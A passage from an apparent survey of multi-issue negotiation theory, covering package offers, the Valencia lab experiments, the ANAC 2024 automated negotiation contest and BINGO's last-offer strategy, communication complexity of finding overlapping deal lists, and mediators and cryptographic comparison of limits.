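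Packages don't remove every loss when there are only a few issues. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency*, showed that a procedure must generally give up some efficiency to get parties to reveal their preferences honestly, even when they don't quarrel over how to divide the gains. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, studies two parties and two assets, the smallest case beyond a single item. The outcome in that case depends on who owns which asset and on whether the assets are worth more together than apart.

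### Three items in Valencia

With only three items, the parties can't work out the total by averaging, so an experimenter who wants them to know it has to tell them. Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023), in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, told participants the total in experiments at the University of Valencia. The main treatments had 510 participants, and there were 930 including further versions.

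In each of ten rounds, a buyer and a seller bargained over three items. The buyer's value and the seller's cost for each item were drawn from 0 to 33. The total gain averaged 17, with a standard deviation of about 14. The players could make, accept, reject or withdraw price offers at any time, but couldn't talk. After the first minute, the bargaining had a 4% chance of breaking down every ten seconds.

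In some pairs, each player knew only their own values; in others, they also knew the total gain; and in the rest, they knew everything. Within each group, some pairs could make offers on packages of items and others only on single items. The table shows how often players traded the items that were worth trading. "Small" items have a gain of 8 or less, and the best procedure for a single item would leave them untraded.

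| What the players knew | Offers allowed | Small items traded | All worthwhile items traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own values only | Both versions pooled | 57% | 76% |
| Own values and the total gain | Single items | 54% | 72% |
| Own values and the total gain | Packages too | 72% | 79% |
| Everything | Both versions pooled | 81% | 82% |

Knowing the total helped with small items only when players could also make package offers, as the theory predicts. The benefit came entirely from rounds in which two or three items were worth trading, and package offers didn't help when only one was. The difference between 72% and 81% in the last two rows wasn't statistically significant, so knowing the total alone gave players most of the benefit of full information.

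The pattern reversed for large items, those with a gain above 15. Players who knew only their own values traded these 91% of the time, those who knew the total and could offer packages 85%, and those who knew everything 79%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and pairs captured 75% to 82% of the possible gains, with no significant differences among the six treatments. Even players who knew everything, and so had no hidden values to overcome, missed about a fifth of the possible gains.

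Bochet and colleagues attribute the failures among informed players to brinkmanship. After the bargaining, each participant chose between lotteries and proposed a split of a small sum. Those who chose riskier lotteries or tried to keep more than half of the sum were more willing to delay, and their talks failed more often when the total was known. These traits made no difference among players who knew only their own values. A player who knows there is 40 to share may risk a breakdown to get 25, while one who doesn't know the total has less reason to feel short-changed.

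The players also used packages differently from the theory. They usually began with offers on single items and turned to packages later. An easy early agreement on one item left them without information they needed for the rest, because they no longer knew how much gain remained. Players who knew the total demanded on average 52% of it for a single item, about 61% for a pair and about 78% for all three items. These higher demands meant that packages took several rounds of offers to settle. Players were much more likely to agree in sequences where at least one offer split the difference between the latest two.

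In *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals* (2025), Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues, joined by Christis Tombazos and Omar Al-Ubaydli, ran their own laboratory test of the rug theory. Participants weren't told the total but could work it out from the distribution of values, which is closer to the averaging argument. Bochet and colleagues note that the experiment also varied the number of items and whether the parties could communicate. Jackson and colleagues conclude that trade can be efficient despite the hidden values, provided the parties can make rich enough offers. They also extend the experiments to totals that are known only roughly or not at all.

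Both experiments support the claim that package offers help parties who know the total. The Valencia result is weaker support for the claim that these offers raise the overall gain, because the extra deals were worth little and players lost some large ones.

### When the uncertainty does not average out

The figures at the start of this section assume independent items. If the gains on any two items instead have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because a rise in wages would raise the supplier's cost for every item, the standard deviation of the total gain from 100 items is 7.8 instead of 2.4. However many items the parties add, the standard deviation never falls below 45% of the average total gain.

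The quota also has to match the true frequencies. If it lets the buyer report a value of 1 for only 20 items in every 100, but the buyer values 40 in every 100 at 1, the buyer must misreport at least 20 of 100 items and at least 2,000 of 10,000. The share of misreports therefore no longer shrinks as the number of items grows. Package offers avoid this problem because they need no quota, but the parties then need to know the total from some other source.

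The case is harder when each side has an outside option for the whole contract. Suppose the supplier and the buyer know that a contract for n items would create a total gain of n/6, and that both are honest about every item. Each also has a private offer from someone else for the entire contract, which they would give up by signing this one. The supplier's outside offer is worth x times the total gain and the buyer's is worth y times the total gain, where x and y are independent and uniform from 0 to 1. A deal is worthwhile only if x + y is less than 1, which happens half the time.

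If x is the seller's limit, s, and 1 − y is the buyer's limit, b, this is the sealed-bid game for one item. Both limits are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and a deal is worthwhile when b is greater than s, creating a net gain of b − s in units of the total. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies again, and the best procedure completes the deal only when b − s is at least 1/4.

| | 100 items | 10,000 items |
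|---|---|---|
| Total gain from the contract | 16.7 | 1,667 |
| Supplier's other offer | 8 | 800 |
| Buyer's other offer | 6 | 600 |
| Net gain from signing | 2.7 | 267 |
| Smallest net gain at which the best procedure makes a deal | 4.2 | 417 |

In both columns, an agreement zone exists but the parties reach no deal. Under the best procedure, they miss 44% of the available agreements and 15.6% of the possible net gains, whether the contract has 100 items or 10,000.

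The problem arises because the outside offers grow with the contract. Such offers are common. A rival supplier usually quotes for the whole order, and a buyer who could place a hundred items elsewhere has a hundred times as much to fall back on as a buyer of one. If each offer were instead worth between 0 and 1 regardless of the number of items, the parties could split a known total of 16.7 in any way that gave each side at least 1, and they would never miss a deal.

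The Valencia players had no such alternative to hide, since anyone who made no deal simply earned nothing from that round.

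## The 2024 automated negotiation contest: known preferences, hidden reservation values

In the rug example, both sides knew the total gain but not what each rug was worth to the other. In a 2024 contest for software agents, by contrast, each agent could look up how much every possible deal was worth to its opponent, and the only thing it didn't know was the opponent's limit. The organisers hoped that agents would learn the limit from the opponent's offers, but most entrants made hardly any informative offers.

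### The rules

The contest, the Automated Negotiation League (ANL), was the main league of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). According to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2025), in *[COMP24] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2024 Challenges and Results*, 21 teams entered. Two agents took turns to accept the last offer, make a new one or walk away, with a deadline between 10 and 10,000 rounds. There was no penalty for delay before the deadline. If the talks failed, each agent got its own reservation value.

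ANL's published contest code sets 900 to 1,100 possible deals per negotiation, each worth between 0 and 1 to each side. An agent's score is the average, across its negotiations, of the outcome's value to it minus its reservation value. In about one negotiation in twenty, any gain for one side was a loss for the other. In many others, some deals were better than others for both sides, so agents had to find good deals as well as claim a large share of their value.

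The rules (ANL, 2023) also forbade agents to store anything between negotiations, so they could not learn an opponent's usual mark-up over repeated meetings, the approach Zeng and Sycara had suggested.

The code drew each side's limit at random, but always below that side's value for the deal with the highest product of scores. In the pump example, that deal is middle price, fast delivery and short warranty (55 × 60 = 3,300), so the supplier's limit would be somewhere from 0 to 55 and the buyer's from 0 to 60. Both sides would accept that deal, so an agreement zone existed in every negotiation, and every failure was a missed deal. An agent that knew how the code drew the limits could name a deal that its opponent was certain to accept, and would propose something else only in the hope of getting more.

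### The last offer

Dave de Jonge's agent BINGO, published in 2025 after the contest, works out how much more to ask for by treating every limit in the possible range as equally likely and reasoning backwards from the last round.

Take a pie of size 1. The product of the two shares is highest at an even split, so both limits lie between 0 and 0.5. In the last round, the responding agent gains nothing by refusing a share above its limit. If the proposer demands x, with x at least 0.5, the responder gets 1 − x and accepts if its limit is no higher than that, which has probability 2(1 − x). A proposer with limit r therefore expects to gain

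(x − r) × 2(1 − x)

above its limit. This is greatest at x = 1/2 + r/2, halfway between its limit and the whole pie.

| Proposer's limit | Final demand | Chance of acceptance | Expected score, counting the limit if talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 90% | 0.505 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 80% | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 70% | 0.545 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 60% | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.625 |

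An agent with a reservation value of 0.2 demands 0.6. It gets 0.6 four times in five and 0.2 when there is no deal, so its expected payoff is 0.52. Demanding 0.5 would guarantee it 0.5. The higher demand raises its expected payoff by 0.02, but it adds a one-in-five risk of no deal and lowers the opponent's expected gain from 0.25 to 0.16.

Averaged over all limits, a quarter of these final offers fail. The proposer gains 0.29 on average and the responder 0.15, out of a possible total of 0.5, so an eighth of the possible gains is lost. This loss is avoidable, since an even split suits every pair. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply here because it covers only cases where the buyer's and seller's possible limits overlap. The loss arises because one side makes a final take-it-or-leave-it offer and does better on average by risking rejection.

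When the agent has a list of deals instead of a pie to divide, it makes the same calculation for each deal. Suppose the pump supplier has a limit of 20 and makes the last offer.

| Deal proposed | Supplier's gain if accepted | Chance that the buyer accepts | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High price, medium delivery, short warranty (90/20) | 70 | 1/3 | 23 |
| High price, fast delivery, short warranty (80/40) | 60 | 2/3 | 40 |
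| Middle price, fast delivery, short warranty (55/60) | 35 | 1 | 35 |

The supplier proposes the second deal and fails to reach an agreement one time in three. Only a supplier with a limit below 5 would propose the safe deal.

### Why agents waited

Before the last round, BINGO learns from offers by assuming that no agent offers a deal worth less to it than its own limit, so each offer caps the offerer's possible limit. An agent that demands 0.8 of the pie reveals nothing, because its opponent already knows the limit is at most 0.5. If the agent offers to take 0.45, its limit must be 0.45 or less.

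Under this rule, an agent gains nothing by conceding early. Suppose agent A, with a limit of 0.2, will make the last offer, and agent B makes the one before it. A expects 0.52 from the last round, so B might offer A 0.52 and keep 0.48. But A can then infer that B's limit is at most 0.48. This raises the chance that B would accept 0.4 in the last round from 80% to 83%, so A now expects 0.533. If B offers 0.54, A expects 0.548. Refusing remains better for A until B offers 0.6, which A would have demanded in the last round. B also doesn't know A's limit, so it might offer 0.6 to an opponent that would have asked for only 0.5.

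Most of the contest's agents behaved much as this argument predicts, although their designers may not have reasoned this way. Aydoğan and colleagues report that most agents waited until the last moment and conceded nothing before then. Because delay carried no penalty, an agent risked nothing by waiting. People in Camerer and colleagues' ten-second experiment also left most of their deals to the end, as do the parties in Sandholm and Vulkan's model.

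Waiting also deprives the opponent of evidence. If an agent repeats its favourite deal 5,000 times, the opponent learns no more from the last repetition than from the first, so thousands of rounds help only if somebody concedes.

MiCRO, an earlier strategy of de Jonge's that the organisers supplied as an example, does not estimate the opponent's reservation value. It moves to its next-best offer only when the opponent has made enough new offers. If the opponent keeps repeating one offer, MiCRO stops conceding after its second offer. According to ANL's notes, MiCRO may fail to agree even with a copy of itself if either agent's reservation value is high or there are few rounds. With 1,000 possible deals and a deadline of 10 rounds, two MiCRO agents would usually run out of time while still proposing deals near the top of their own rankings.

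### How the agents finished

ANAC published the scores of the ten finalists. The table shows the top three and the two other finalists for which the organisers named a method of estimating limits. The last column shows how close each agent's deals came to the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains above their limits, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Place | Agent | Approach | Average gain above own limit | Closeness to the balanced deal |
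|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shochan | Chose when to concede by type of negotiation | 0.4051 | 0.8847 |
| 2 | UOAgent | Purely time-based | 0.4038 | 0.8668 |
| 3 | AgentRenting2024 | Neural network | 0.3939 | 0.8654 |
| 7 | Nayesian2 | Bayesian learning | 0.3328 | 0.8782 |
| 8 | CARCAgent | Curve fitting and linear regression | 0.3130 | 0.8809 |

Shochan came first on both measures. According to Aydoğan and colleagues, it stood out because it considered how the two sides' scores were related, as well as adapting to its opponent's behaviour. If a concession lowers an agent's score by 0.05 and raises its opponent's by 0.2, conceding gradually makes an agreement much more likely at little loss to the agent. In such negotiations, Shochan conceded gradually instead of waiting for the last moment. An agent can recognise these cases from the two score functions alone, and the rules provided both.

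UOAgent finished 0.0013 behind the winner, Shochan. That gap is too small to show that Shochan was better, and UOAgent's result shows that an agent could do about as well without estimating the limit.

The results don't show that estimating reservation values was useless. The agent with a neural network came third, within 3% of the winner. Among the finalists, the curve-fitting agent ranked second and the Bayesian agent third on closeness to the balanced deal, so they may have found fair agreements while claiming less for themselves. The agents also differed in how they made offers and when they accepted them, so a low score can't be attributed to the estimates alone. In the competition's other league, where agents ran simulated factories, several agents modelled their opponents, but the winners of both tracks did not.

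### What an estimate is worth

A correct estimate would help a lot in the last round. The agent with a limit of 0.2 expects 0.52 if it knows only that its opponent's limit is somewhere from 0 to 0.5. If it knew the opponent's exact limit, it could demand everything above that limit and would expect 0.75. If it knew only whether the opponent's limit was above or below 0.25, it would expect 0.625, because it could demand 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, and the opponent would always accept.

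But underestimating the opponent's limit can hurt an agent much more than overestimating it. Suppose the limit is 0.35, so the best demand is 0.65. An agent that estimates 0.4 demands 0.6 and loses 0.05. An agent that estimates 0.3 demands 0.7, the opponent refuses, and the agent loses 0.45. An agent should therefore demand less than its best guess allows, and reduce its demand further the less certain it is.

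The curve-fitting agent that the organisers gave entrants as an example shows that an estimate can add little in practice. It assumes that the opponent follows a concession curve of the kind described earlier, and fits the curve's pace and end point to the offers so far. Like BINGO, it assumes that the opponent's limit is no higher than the lowest value the opponent has offered to take. According to ANL's notes, it sometimes did better than an agent that conceded along the same curve without learning, but not in general.

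One reason is that the agent needs concessions to learn from. It first assumes that the opponent's limit is zero, and it starts fitting only after it has seen offers with ten different values. An opponent that waits never supplies them, and in a ten-round negotiation no opponent can supply them until the final moments.

Another reason is how the agent uses its estimate. It lists the deals it believes both sides would accept, then works down from its favourite to its least favourite, which it reaches at the deadline. In the pie, a higher estimate of the opponent's limit removes only the greediest demands, so the last deal on the list is still barely above the agent's own limit. Even with a perfect estimate, an agent with a limit of 0.2 would end by asking for hardly more than 0.2, whereas BINGO would ask for 0.6 without any estimate.

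A simplified version appears in ANL's tutorial, where four agents played 48 negotiations over one set of deals. The curve fitter averaged 0.56 above its limit, while an agent that conceded late on a fixed schedule averaged 0.65. This is a small demonstration with a single set of scores, but individual negotiations in the tutorial help explain the fitter's lower score. Against an opponent that lowered its demands steadily, the fitter proposed only deals that both sides could accept in the second half of the negotiation. Against another curve fitter, it kept proposing deals below the opponent's limit, because the opponent's offers depended on its own changing estimates and didn't follow the assumed curve.

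### Where BINGO could go wrong

BINGO assumes that limits are spread evenly, which is how the contest generated them. Outside the contest, that assumption could be badly wrong. If every opponent's limit lay between 0.4 and 0.5, an agent with a limit of 0.2 that demanded 0.6 would be refused by all opponents except those exactly at 0.4, while an even split would always be accepted.

BINGO's calculation of the last offer is its most robust part, because a responding agent does best to accept any final offer above its own limit, whatever it believes. The calculation needs only a reasonable estimate of how likely each limit is, and an opponent that doesn't refuse good deals out of spite or by mistake.

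The rule for learning from earlier offers is weaker because it assumes that an offer reveals only an upper bound on the offerer's limit, while an offer calculated from a limit can reveal the limit itself. If an opponent knows that BINGO's final demand is 1/2 + r/2, where r is BINGO's limit, a demand of 0.6 shows that the limit is 0.2. This does no harm in the last round, because the opponent can only accept or refuse. If BINGO made the same demand one round earlier, the opponent could refuse it and demand 0.8, and BINGO would get no more than its limit. With around 1,000 possible shares of the pie, the opponent could work out the limit to within about 0.002. If the opponent used only the upper bound, it would learn nothing from the same offer, since 0.6 is above any limit BINGO could have.

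The analysis of earlier rounds therefore assumes that both agents use the cap rule and expect each other to use it. De Jonge's proof that BINGO's strategy is an equilibrium holds only under that rule. An ordinary Bayesian opponent that knew BINGO's strategy would work out which limits lead BINGO to make a particular offer, and would often infer more about BINGO's limit than the cap rule allows. Opponents could also break the rule by mistake. The first example agent in ANL's tutorial sometimes ends up with deals worse than no deal because it makes random offers, including some below its own limit, so its offers put no cap on that limit.

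BINGO may still play well against agents that use other rules. Most of the contest's agents conceded nothing until the last moment, so the result against them would depend mainly on the last offer, where BINGO's calculation is soundest. An opponent written to exploit BINGO's earlier offers would be more dangerous.

Because the contest guaranteed that a deal existed, an agent that received only extreme demands for thousands of rounds could still safely assume it had something to gain by staying, which isn't so in games where the agreement zone may be nearly empty.

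### The following year's contest

The 2025 league set a different task, so it didn't test whether another agent could beat BINGO at the earlier one. According to *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026), one "center agent" negotiated with several opponents in turn and was scored on the combination of deals it made. Seventeen teams entered, and 12 reached the final. One of the winners, SAC Agent, learned its strategy by trial and error using Soft Actor-Critic. It averaged 0.733 as the center agent and 0.064 as one of the opponents.

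The new task also changes what negotiators have to estimate. Suppose a buyer needs ten pumps and has already bought eight from the first two suppliers it met. The least it would accept from the third depends on those purchases and on what it expects from a fourth supplier it hasn't met. A single number drawn at the start therefore can't describe its limit, and a supplier that correctly inferred the limit from the buyer's earlier talks would be wrong about it in the next one.

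## Two private lists of acceptable deals: the cost of finding an overlap

The contest's agents could look up what every deal was worth to the other side. Suppose instead that a supplier and a buyer know nothing about each other's preferences, but both are honest and only want to find out whether some deal suits them both. Each has a private list of the deals it would accept. Deciding whether the two lists overlap is called the set disjointness problem in computer science, and its difficulty is measured by the number of bits (yes-or-no signals) the two sides must exchange.

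### Arbitrary lists

The supplier can send 18 bits, one for each pump deal, to show which deals it would accept. The buyer checks them against its own list and replies with the answer.

If the lists can be arbitrary, no exact method can always finish in fewer than 18 bits. Each possible supplier's list can be paired with a buyer's list of exactly the deals it lacks, so that the two don't overlap. This gives 2^18, or 262,144, pairs. Suppose the pairs built from two different supplier's lists, A and B, led to identical conversations. Each side sees only its own list and the messages, so a supplier with A and a buyer with the deals missing from B would also have that conversation, as would a supplier with B and a buyer with the deals missing from A. All of them would conclude that no deal was possible. But A and B differ, so one contains a deal that the other lacks, and one of these mixed pairs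 shares that deal. Each of the 262,144 pairs therefore needs its own conversation, and distinguishing that many conversations takes at least 18 bits.

The number of bits needed to find an overlap grows in proportion to the number of deals, even if the parties choose their messages partly at random and accept an occasional wrong answer. Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger, and separately Alexander Razborov, proved this in 1992. The same approach can check whether two long lists are identical using only a few bits. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) recommend the overlap result as the one theorem to remember from the field.

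Each added issue multiplies the number of possible deals. Ten issues with four options each allow more than a million. Ordinary haggling is also an exchange of messages, so the limit applies to it too.

Proving that a deal exists is much easier than proving that none does. Anyone who knows of a deal on both lists can simply name it, which takes 20 bits even when there are a million possible deals. But the argument about mixed pairs also applies to proofs that the lists don't overlap, so even an outsider who had seen both lists might need a million bits to convince both parties. Two parties who have rejected hundreds of proposals may therefore have no quick way to confirm that they should stop.

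### Short lists and opposed interests

Bargainers can compare their lists with less communication when both lists are short. Johan Håstad and Avi Wigderson found a randomised method in which the amount of communication depends on the length of the lists and not on the number of possible deals. *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Set Disjointness* (2007) and *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describe the method.

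Suppose each party would accept ten deals out of a million. Both can see the same public sequence of random sets, each containing about half of all the deals. The supplier looks for a set that contains its whole list and sends that set's number. A random set contains all ten deals about once in 1,024 tries, so the number takes about ten bits. The buyer then crosses out every deal on its list that isn't in the set, which removes about half of the deals the supplier would refuse and none that it would accept. Next, the buyer sends the number of a set that contains what is left of its own list, and the two continue taking turns. If the lists don't overlap, they shrink to nothing after a few exchanges. The procedure takes a few dozen bits, whereas naming ten deals takes about 200.

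Unrelated lists are fairly easy to compare. Two random lists of 10,000 deals out of a million would share about 100, so an overlap is almost certain, while two random lists of 100 would almost never share one. Whether the lists overlap is uncertain only when they have around 1,000 entries, the square root of a million. *Communication Complexity of Disjointness under Product Distributions* (2026) gives a short proof that, for independently drawn lists, the communication needed grows with the square root of the number of possible deals, which Bottesch, Gavinsky and Klauck first established in 2015.

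Negotiators' lists are usually related, because terms that suit one side often hurt the other. When both limits in the pump contract are 60, the lists contain seven and nine deals and have none in common, whereas unrelated lists of those lengths would share 3.5 on average. Razborov's proof also relies on lists that overlap less than unrelated lists would. Each contains about a quarter of all the entries, but they share at most one.

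### Sending scores instead of a list

Real lists usually have a structure that makes them shorter to describe. Five issues with 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 options make 720 deals, so an arbitrary list takes 720 bits, one per deal. If a party values a deal by adding up its scores for the chosen options, 19 option scores and a minimum total determine its list. Each of these 20 numbers takes seven bits if it is a whole number from 0 to 100, so the list takes 140 bits.

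| Negotiation | Possible deals (and bits for an arbitrary list) | Bits for the scores and limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pump contract | 18 | 63 |
| Five issues with 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 options | 720 | 140 |
| Ten issues with 4 options each | 1,048,576 | 287 |
| Twenty issues with 4 options each | 1.1 trillion | 567 |

For the pump contract, the scores take longer to send than the list. Adding issues quickly favors the scores, because each new issue adds a few scores but multiplies the number of deals.

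If the value of one option depends on another, the parties need extra numbers for each combination that matters, and searching becomes harder. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* shows how to limit this extra work when only some issues interact. Twenty yes-or-no issues have about a million combinations. Suppose 18 of the issues form two groups of nine, which affect each other only through the remaining two. For each of the four settings of those two issues, a program can search the groups separately, so it checks 4 × (512 + 512) = 4,096 combinations.

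### When computing is the hard part

Even when each side knows the other's scores and limit, finding a deal can take a lot of computing. A classic problem is to decide whether a set of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals. No known method solves every case quickly, and most researchers believe none exists.

Any such puzzle can be turned into a negotiation with one issue for each number. With the numbers 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, which add up to 30, each issue has two options, giving its points to either the supplier or the buyer, and both sides have a limit of 15. Every deal shares out 30 points, so a deal meets both limits only if each side gets exactly 15. The supplier could take 6 and 9, for example, and the buyer 3, 5 and 7. If the last number is 13 instead of 9, the total is 34 and both limits are 17. The closest split is 16 to 18, so there is no agreement zone. A method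 that could quickly find a feasible deal in every such negotiation would also solve every number puzzle.

A faster method works when the scores are small whole numbers. It takes the issues one at a time and keeps a table of the supplier's possible totals, each with the most points the buyer could have. For the pump contract, the table after the price issue is 50/0, 25/20 and 0/40. Adding delivery produces nine entries. Adding warranty produces 17, one fewer than the number of deals, because two deals give the supplier 50 points and the table keeps the one that gives the buyer 60, not the one that gives it 40. With limits of 55 and 60, the program searches the entries where the supplier has at least 55 and finds 55/60.

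If no deal is worth more than 100 points to the supplier, the table never has more than 101 entries. With twenty issues and four options each, the method then takes about 8,000 steps, while checking every deal takes more than a trillion. For 720 deals, checking them all is just as easy. If scores had 30 digits, however, the table could become too long to be practical, so the method doesn't solve the number puzzle in general.

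*Approximate and Online Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2007) describes two software agents dividing a set of issues, each of which must go entirely to one side. In one example, agent A values two issues at 3 and 1, agent B values them at 1 and 5, and a round of delay halves their value. If B rejects A's first offer, B makes the last offer and takes both issues, which are then worth 3 to B. A's first offer must therefore be worth at least 3 to B, and A does best to keep the first issue and give B the second. With 50 issues, there are about 10^15 possible packages, and finding the best one is hard even though each agent knows the other's values.

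An approximate answer is much easier to find. Fatima and colleagues adapt a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of issues, although cutting the error from 10% to 1% takes about 100 times as long. An approximation is enough to detect a wide zone, but it can't settle whether a zone exists when the best deal leaves one side a single point short. The problem also becomes easy if the parties can divide an issue. In the example with no equal split, they could give the supplier a fifth of the issue worth 5 points, which would leave each side with 17.

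Dunne, Wooldridge and Laurence proved related results in a 2005 paper reprinted in Dunne's *Formal Properties of Argumentation and Negotiation Frameworks* (2009). Their agents trade indivisible resources and can value bundles in any way that a short program can calculate. Even with two agents, it is hard to tell whether another allocation would raise the total value, or whether one could help one agent without hurting the other. Sarit Kraus had earlier proved that it is hard to find an allocation that reaches a given total while guaranteeing each agent a minimum. That problem is close to deciding whether an agreement zone exists.

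When scores add up across issues, the total is easy to maximise, since the parties can pick the option with the most combined points on each issue. In the pump contract, that gives a high price, fast delivery and a short warranty, worth 120 combined points. The additive problem is hard because a deal must also meet each party's separate limit.

Dunne and colleagues also considered agents that trade at most a fixed number of resources at a time, with payments, and accept only trades that leave both sides better off. It is hard even to tell whether a series of such trades leads from one allocation to another that both prefer. Agents that won't accept a temporary loss can therefore miss a good deal, as can negotiators who change one term at a time.

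### A mediator with partial information

A mediator who received both parties' scores and limits could do the computing for them, but the parties may not want to hand these over. Jonker, Robu and Treur (2007), in *An agent architecture for multi-attribute negotiation using incomplete preference information*, point out that parties often can't check whether a mediator is impartial or what it will do with their information. In their own system for negotiating over cars, each agent reveals some of its preferences directly to the other, which guesses the rest from the first agent's bids. The resulting deals were on or close to the frontier where neither side can gain unless the other loses, but the system is meant for parties who already want to cooperate.

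Sarabando, Dias and Vetschera, in *Mediation with incomplete information*, studied a mediator who sees only the offers and a few answers. If parties make gradual concessions, each should prefer its own earlier offers to its later ones, and its own offers to the other side's. Each preference rules out some of the possible weights that a party might give to the issues. The mediator can then look for deals in three ways:

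- find deals that are better for both under every remaining set of weights;
- use one set of weights from the middle of the remaining range;
- draw many sets of weights at random and count how often each deal is better for both.

They applied these methods to an example from Raiffa, in which a builder, Nelson, and a retailer, Amstore, negotiate over a new store. There are 70 possible deals on price, design and completion time. The two had settled on a compromise worth 63 points to Nelson and 54 to Amstore. Each side had also given the mediator two rough comparisons between deals.

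| What the mediator knew | Method | Suggested deal (Nelson/Amstore) |
|---|---|---|
| How each side scored the options within an issue, but not the weights | All three | 75/61 |
| Neither | Better under every set of weights | None; 15 remained possible |
| Neither | Middle weights | 72/63 |
| Neither | Random weights | 62/72 or 64/67 |

Nelson would reject the 62/72 deal because the compromise was worth 63. In simulations, the offers alone were often not enough to produce reliable suggestions, but a few direct comparisons brought the results close to the parties' true preferences.

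Additional accurate information can also make the middle-weights method worse. Suppose that a weight lies somewhere from 0 to 1, its true value is 0.35, and a deal is good for both sides if the weight is below 0.6. Using the middle value, 0.5, the mediator correctly accepts the deal. If the mediator then learns that the weight is above 0.3, the middle value rises to 0.65 and the mediator wrongly rejects the deal.

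These methods are better at improving a compromise than at finding out whether one exists. Before the parties agree, the mediator looks for deals that beat the other side's latest offer. A deal worth 40 points to a buyer beats an offer worth 20, but the buyer will still refuse it if their limit is 60. A party can also lie about whether it likes a proposal. Sarabando and colleagues argue that lying will probably backfire, because the mediator will rule out the party's true weights and make worse suggestions later, but they don't prove that it always does.

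### Moving towards the other side's last offer

Parties can also search without a mediator or any model of each other. In *Multiagent Negotiation on Multiple Issues with Incomplete Information* (Zheng, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2013), each party gradually lowers the value it demands. On its turn, it looks at the deals worth its current demand and proposes the one closest to the other side's last offer. With more than two parties, it measures closeness to the average of everyone's latest offers.

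Zheng and colleagues proved that the offers converge on an agreement if four conditions hold. The parties must eventually concede down to their limits, every issue must vary continuously, and any mixture of two deals that a party accepts must also be acceptable to that party. The agreement zone must also have an interior, meaning that it contains some deal that stays in the zone after any small change to its terms. A list of 18 or 720 separate deals has no interior, so the proof doesn't cover it.

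In simulations with a limit of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, negotiations between two agents took 72 rounds on average, and those among nine agents took 97. The product of the agents' values was 88–93% of the highest possible. All of these negotiations had an agreement zone.

The parties can't tell from the method whether a zone exists. Suppose deals are points on a sheet of paper, with the supplier's and the buyer's favourite deals 80 mm apart. The zone is a sliver 0.4 mm wide if each accepts any deal within 40.2 mm of its favourite, and there is no zone if each accepts only deals within 39.8 mm. Suppose also that both have already conceded to their limits, and that the supplier's first offer is directly to one side of its favourite, at right angles to the line between the favourites. The table shows how far each new offer is from the one before it, starting with the supplier's reply to the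 buyer's first counteroffer.

| Offer | With a zone | Without a zone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 mm | 8.0 mm |
| 2 | 5.2 mm | 5.7 mm |
| 3 | 4.0 mm | 4.5 mm |
| 4 | 3.3 mm | 3.7 mm |
| 5 | 2.8 mm | 3.2 mm |

The gap eventually approaches zero in one case and 0.4 mm in the other. In the first case, it takes more than 30 offers to fall below 0.4 mm, and a party that doesn't know the other's limit can't know in advance where the gap should level off.

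A complete standstill also does not show whether an agreement zone exists. Zheng and colleagues' agents protect themselves from stubborn opponents by conceding only as much as they think the others have conceded. In one simulation, one of five agents stopped conceding partway through. The others noticed within a few rounds and stopped as well, so they never agreed, although a zone existed. They could not tell whether the first agent was being stubborn or had reached its limit.

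### Comparing limits in secret

Cryptography can sometimes replace a trusted mediator. In 1982, Andrew Yao described two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Methods for solving this problem also let a supplier and a buyer find out whether their price limits allow a deal. One party's computer turns the comparison into a series of simple logical steps and replaces every 0 and 1 with a random code. The other party's computer obtains the codes for its own limit without revealing that limit, then follows the codes to the final answer without learning what the intermediate codes mean.

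With several issues, the parties can likewise enter their scores and limits and learn only whether a feasible deal exists, or which one the program chose. The calculation takes at least as long as before, and often longer, because stopping early would reveal something about those scores or limits.

The result can reveal the other side's limit. If the program sets the price halfway between the two limits and the result is 700 euros, a buyer who entered 800 knows that the supplier entered 600. Even a yes-or-no answer reveals information if the buyer can ask again with different numbers. Ten such comparisons are enough to find a limit between 0 and 1,000 euros to the nearest euro.

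Cryptography also can't make the parties enter their true limits, so the incentives to misreport in the sealed-bid game remain. A buyer with a limit of 800 euros could enter 650. If the answer is yes, the buyer knows that the supplier would accept 650 and can refuse to pay more. If the supplier's limit is 700, the answer is no, and they may give up even though any price from 700 to 800 euros would be acceptable to both.

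The parties can safely be honest if the price is fixed before their answers are compared. Suppose a neutral outsider names 700 euros, each side secretly enters whether it would accept, and the program reports a deal only if both say yes. Neither side can change the price by lying, and a side that says no doesn't learn whether the other said yes. But the parties reach no deal when the agreement zone lies wholly above or below 700 euros, as in the single-price equilibrium of the sealed-bid game.

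## A six-party negotiation with 720 possible deals and few acceptable ones

In a six-party negotiation, nearly every party has to accept the deal, and each added party can rule out deals that the others would accept. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, tested language models in such a negotiation, adapted from a classroom exercise that Lawrence Susskind described in 1985. The parties keep their scores and limits secret from each other, but the researchers know them all and can count exactly how many deals would pass.

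### The sports park

A company called SportCo wants to build a sports park in a harbour. It has to settle five issues with five other parties:

- Buildings: on the water, mixed, or on land.
- Ecology: lasting damage, balance, or improvement.
- Hiring: priority for union members, two union workers for every other worker, equal numbers, or no preference.
- Federal loan: $3 billion, $2 billion, $1 billion, or none.
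- Compensation to other cities: $600 million, $450 million, $300 million, $150 million, or none.

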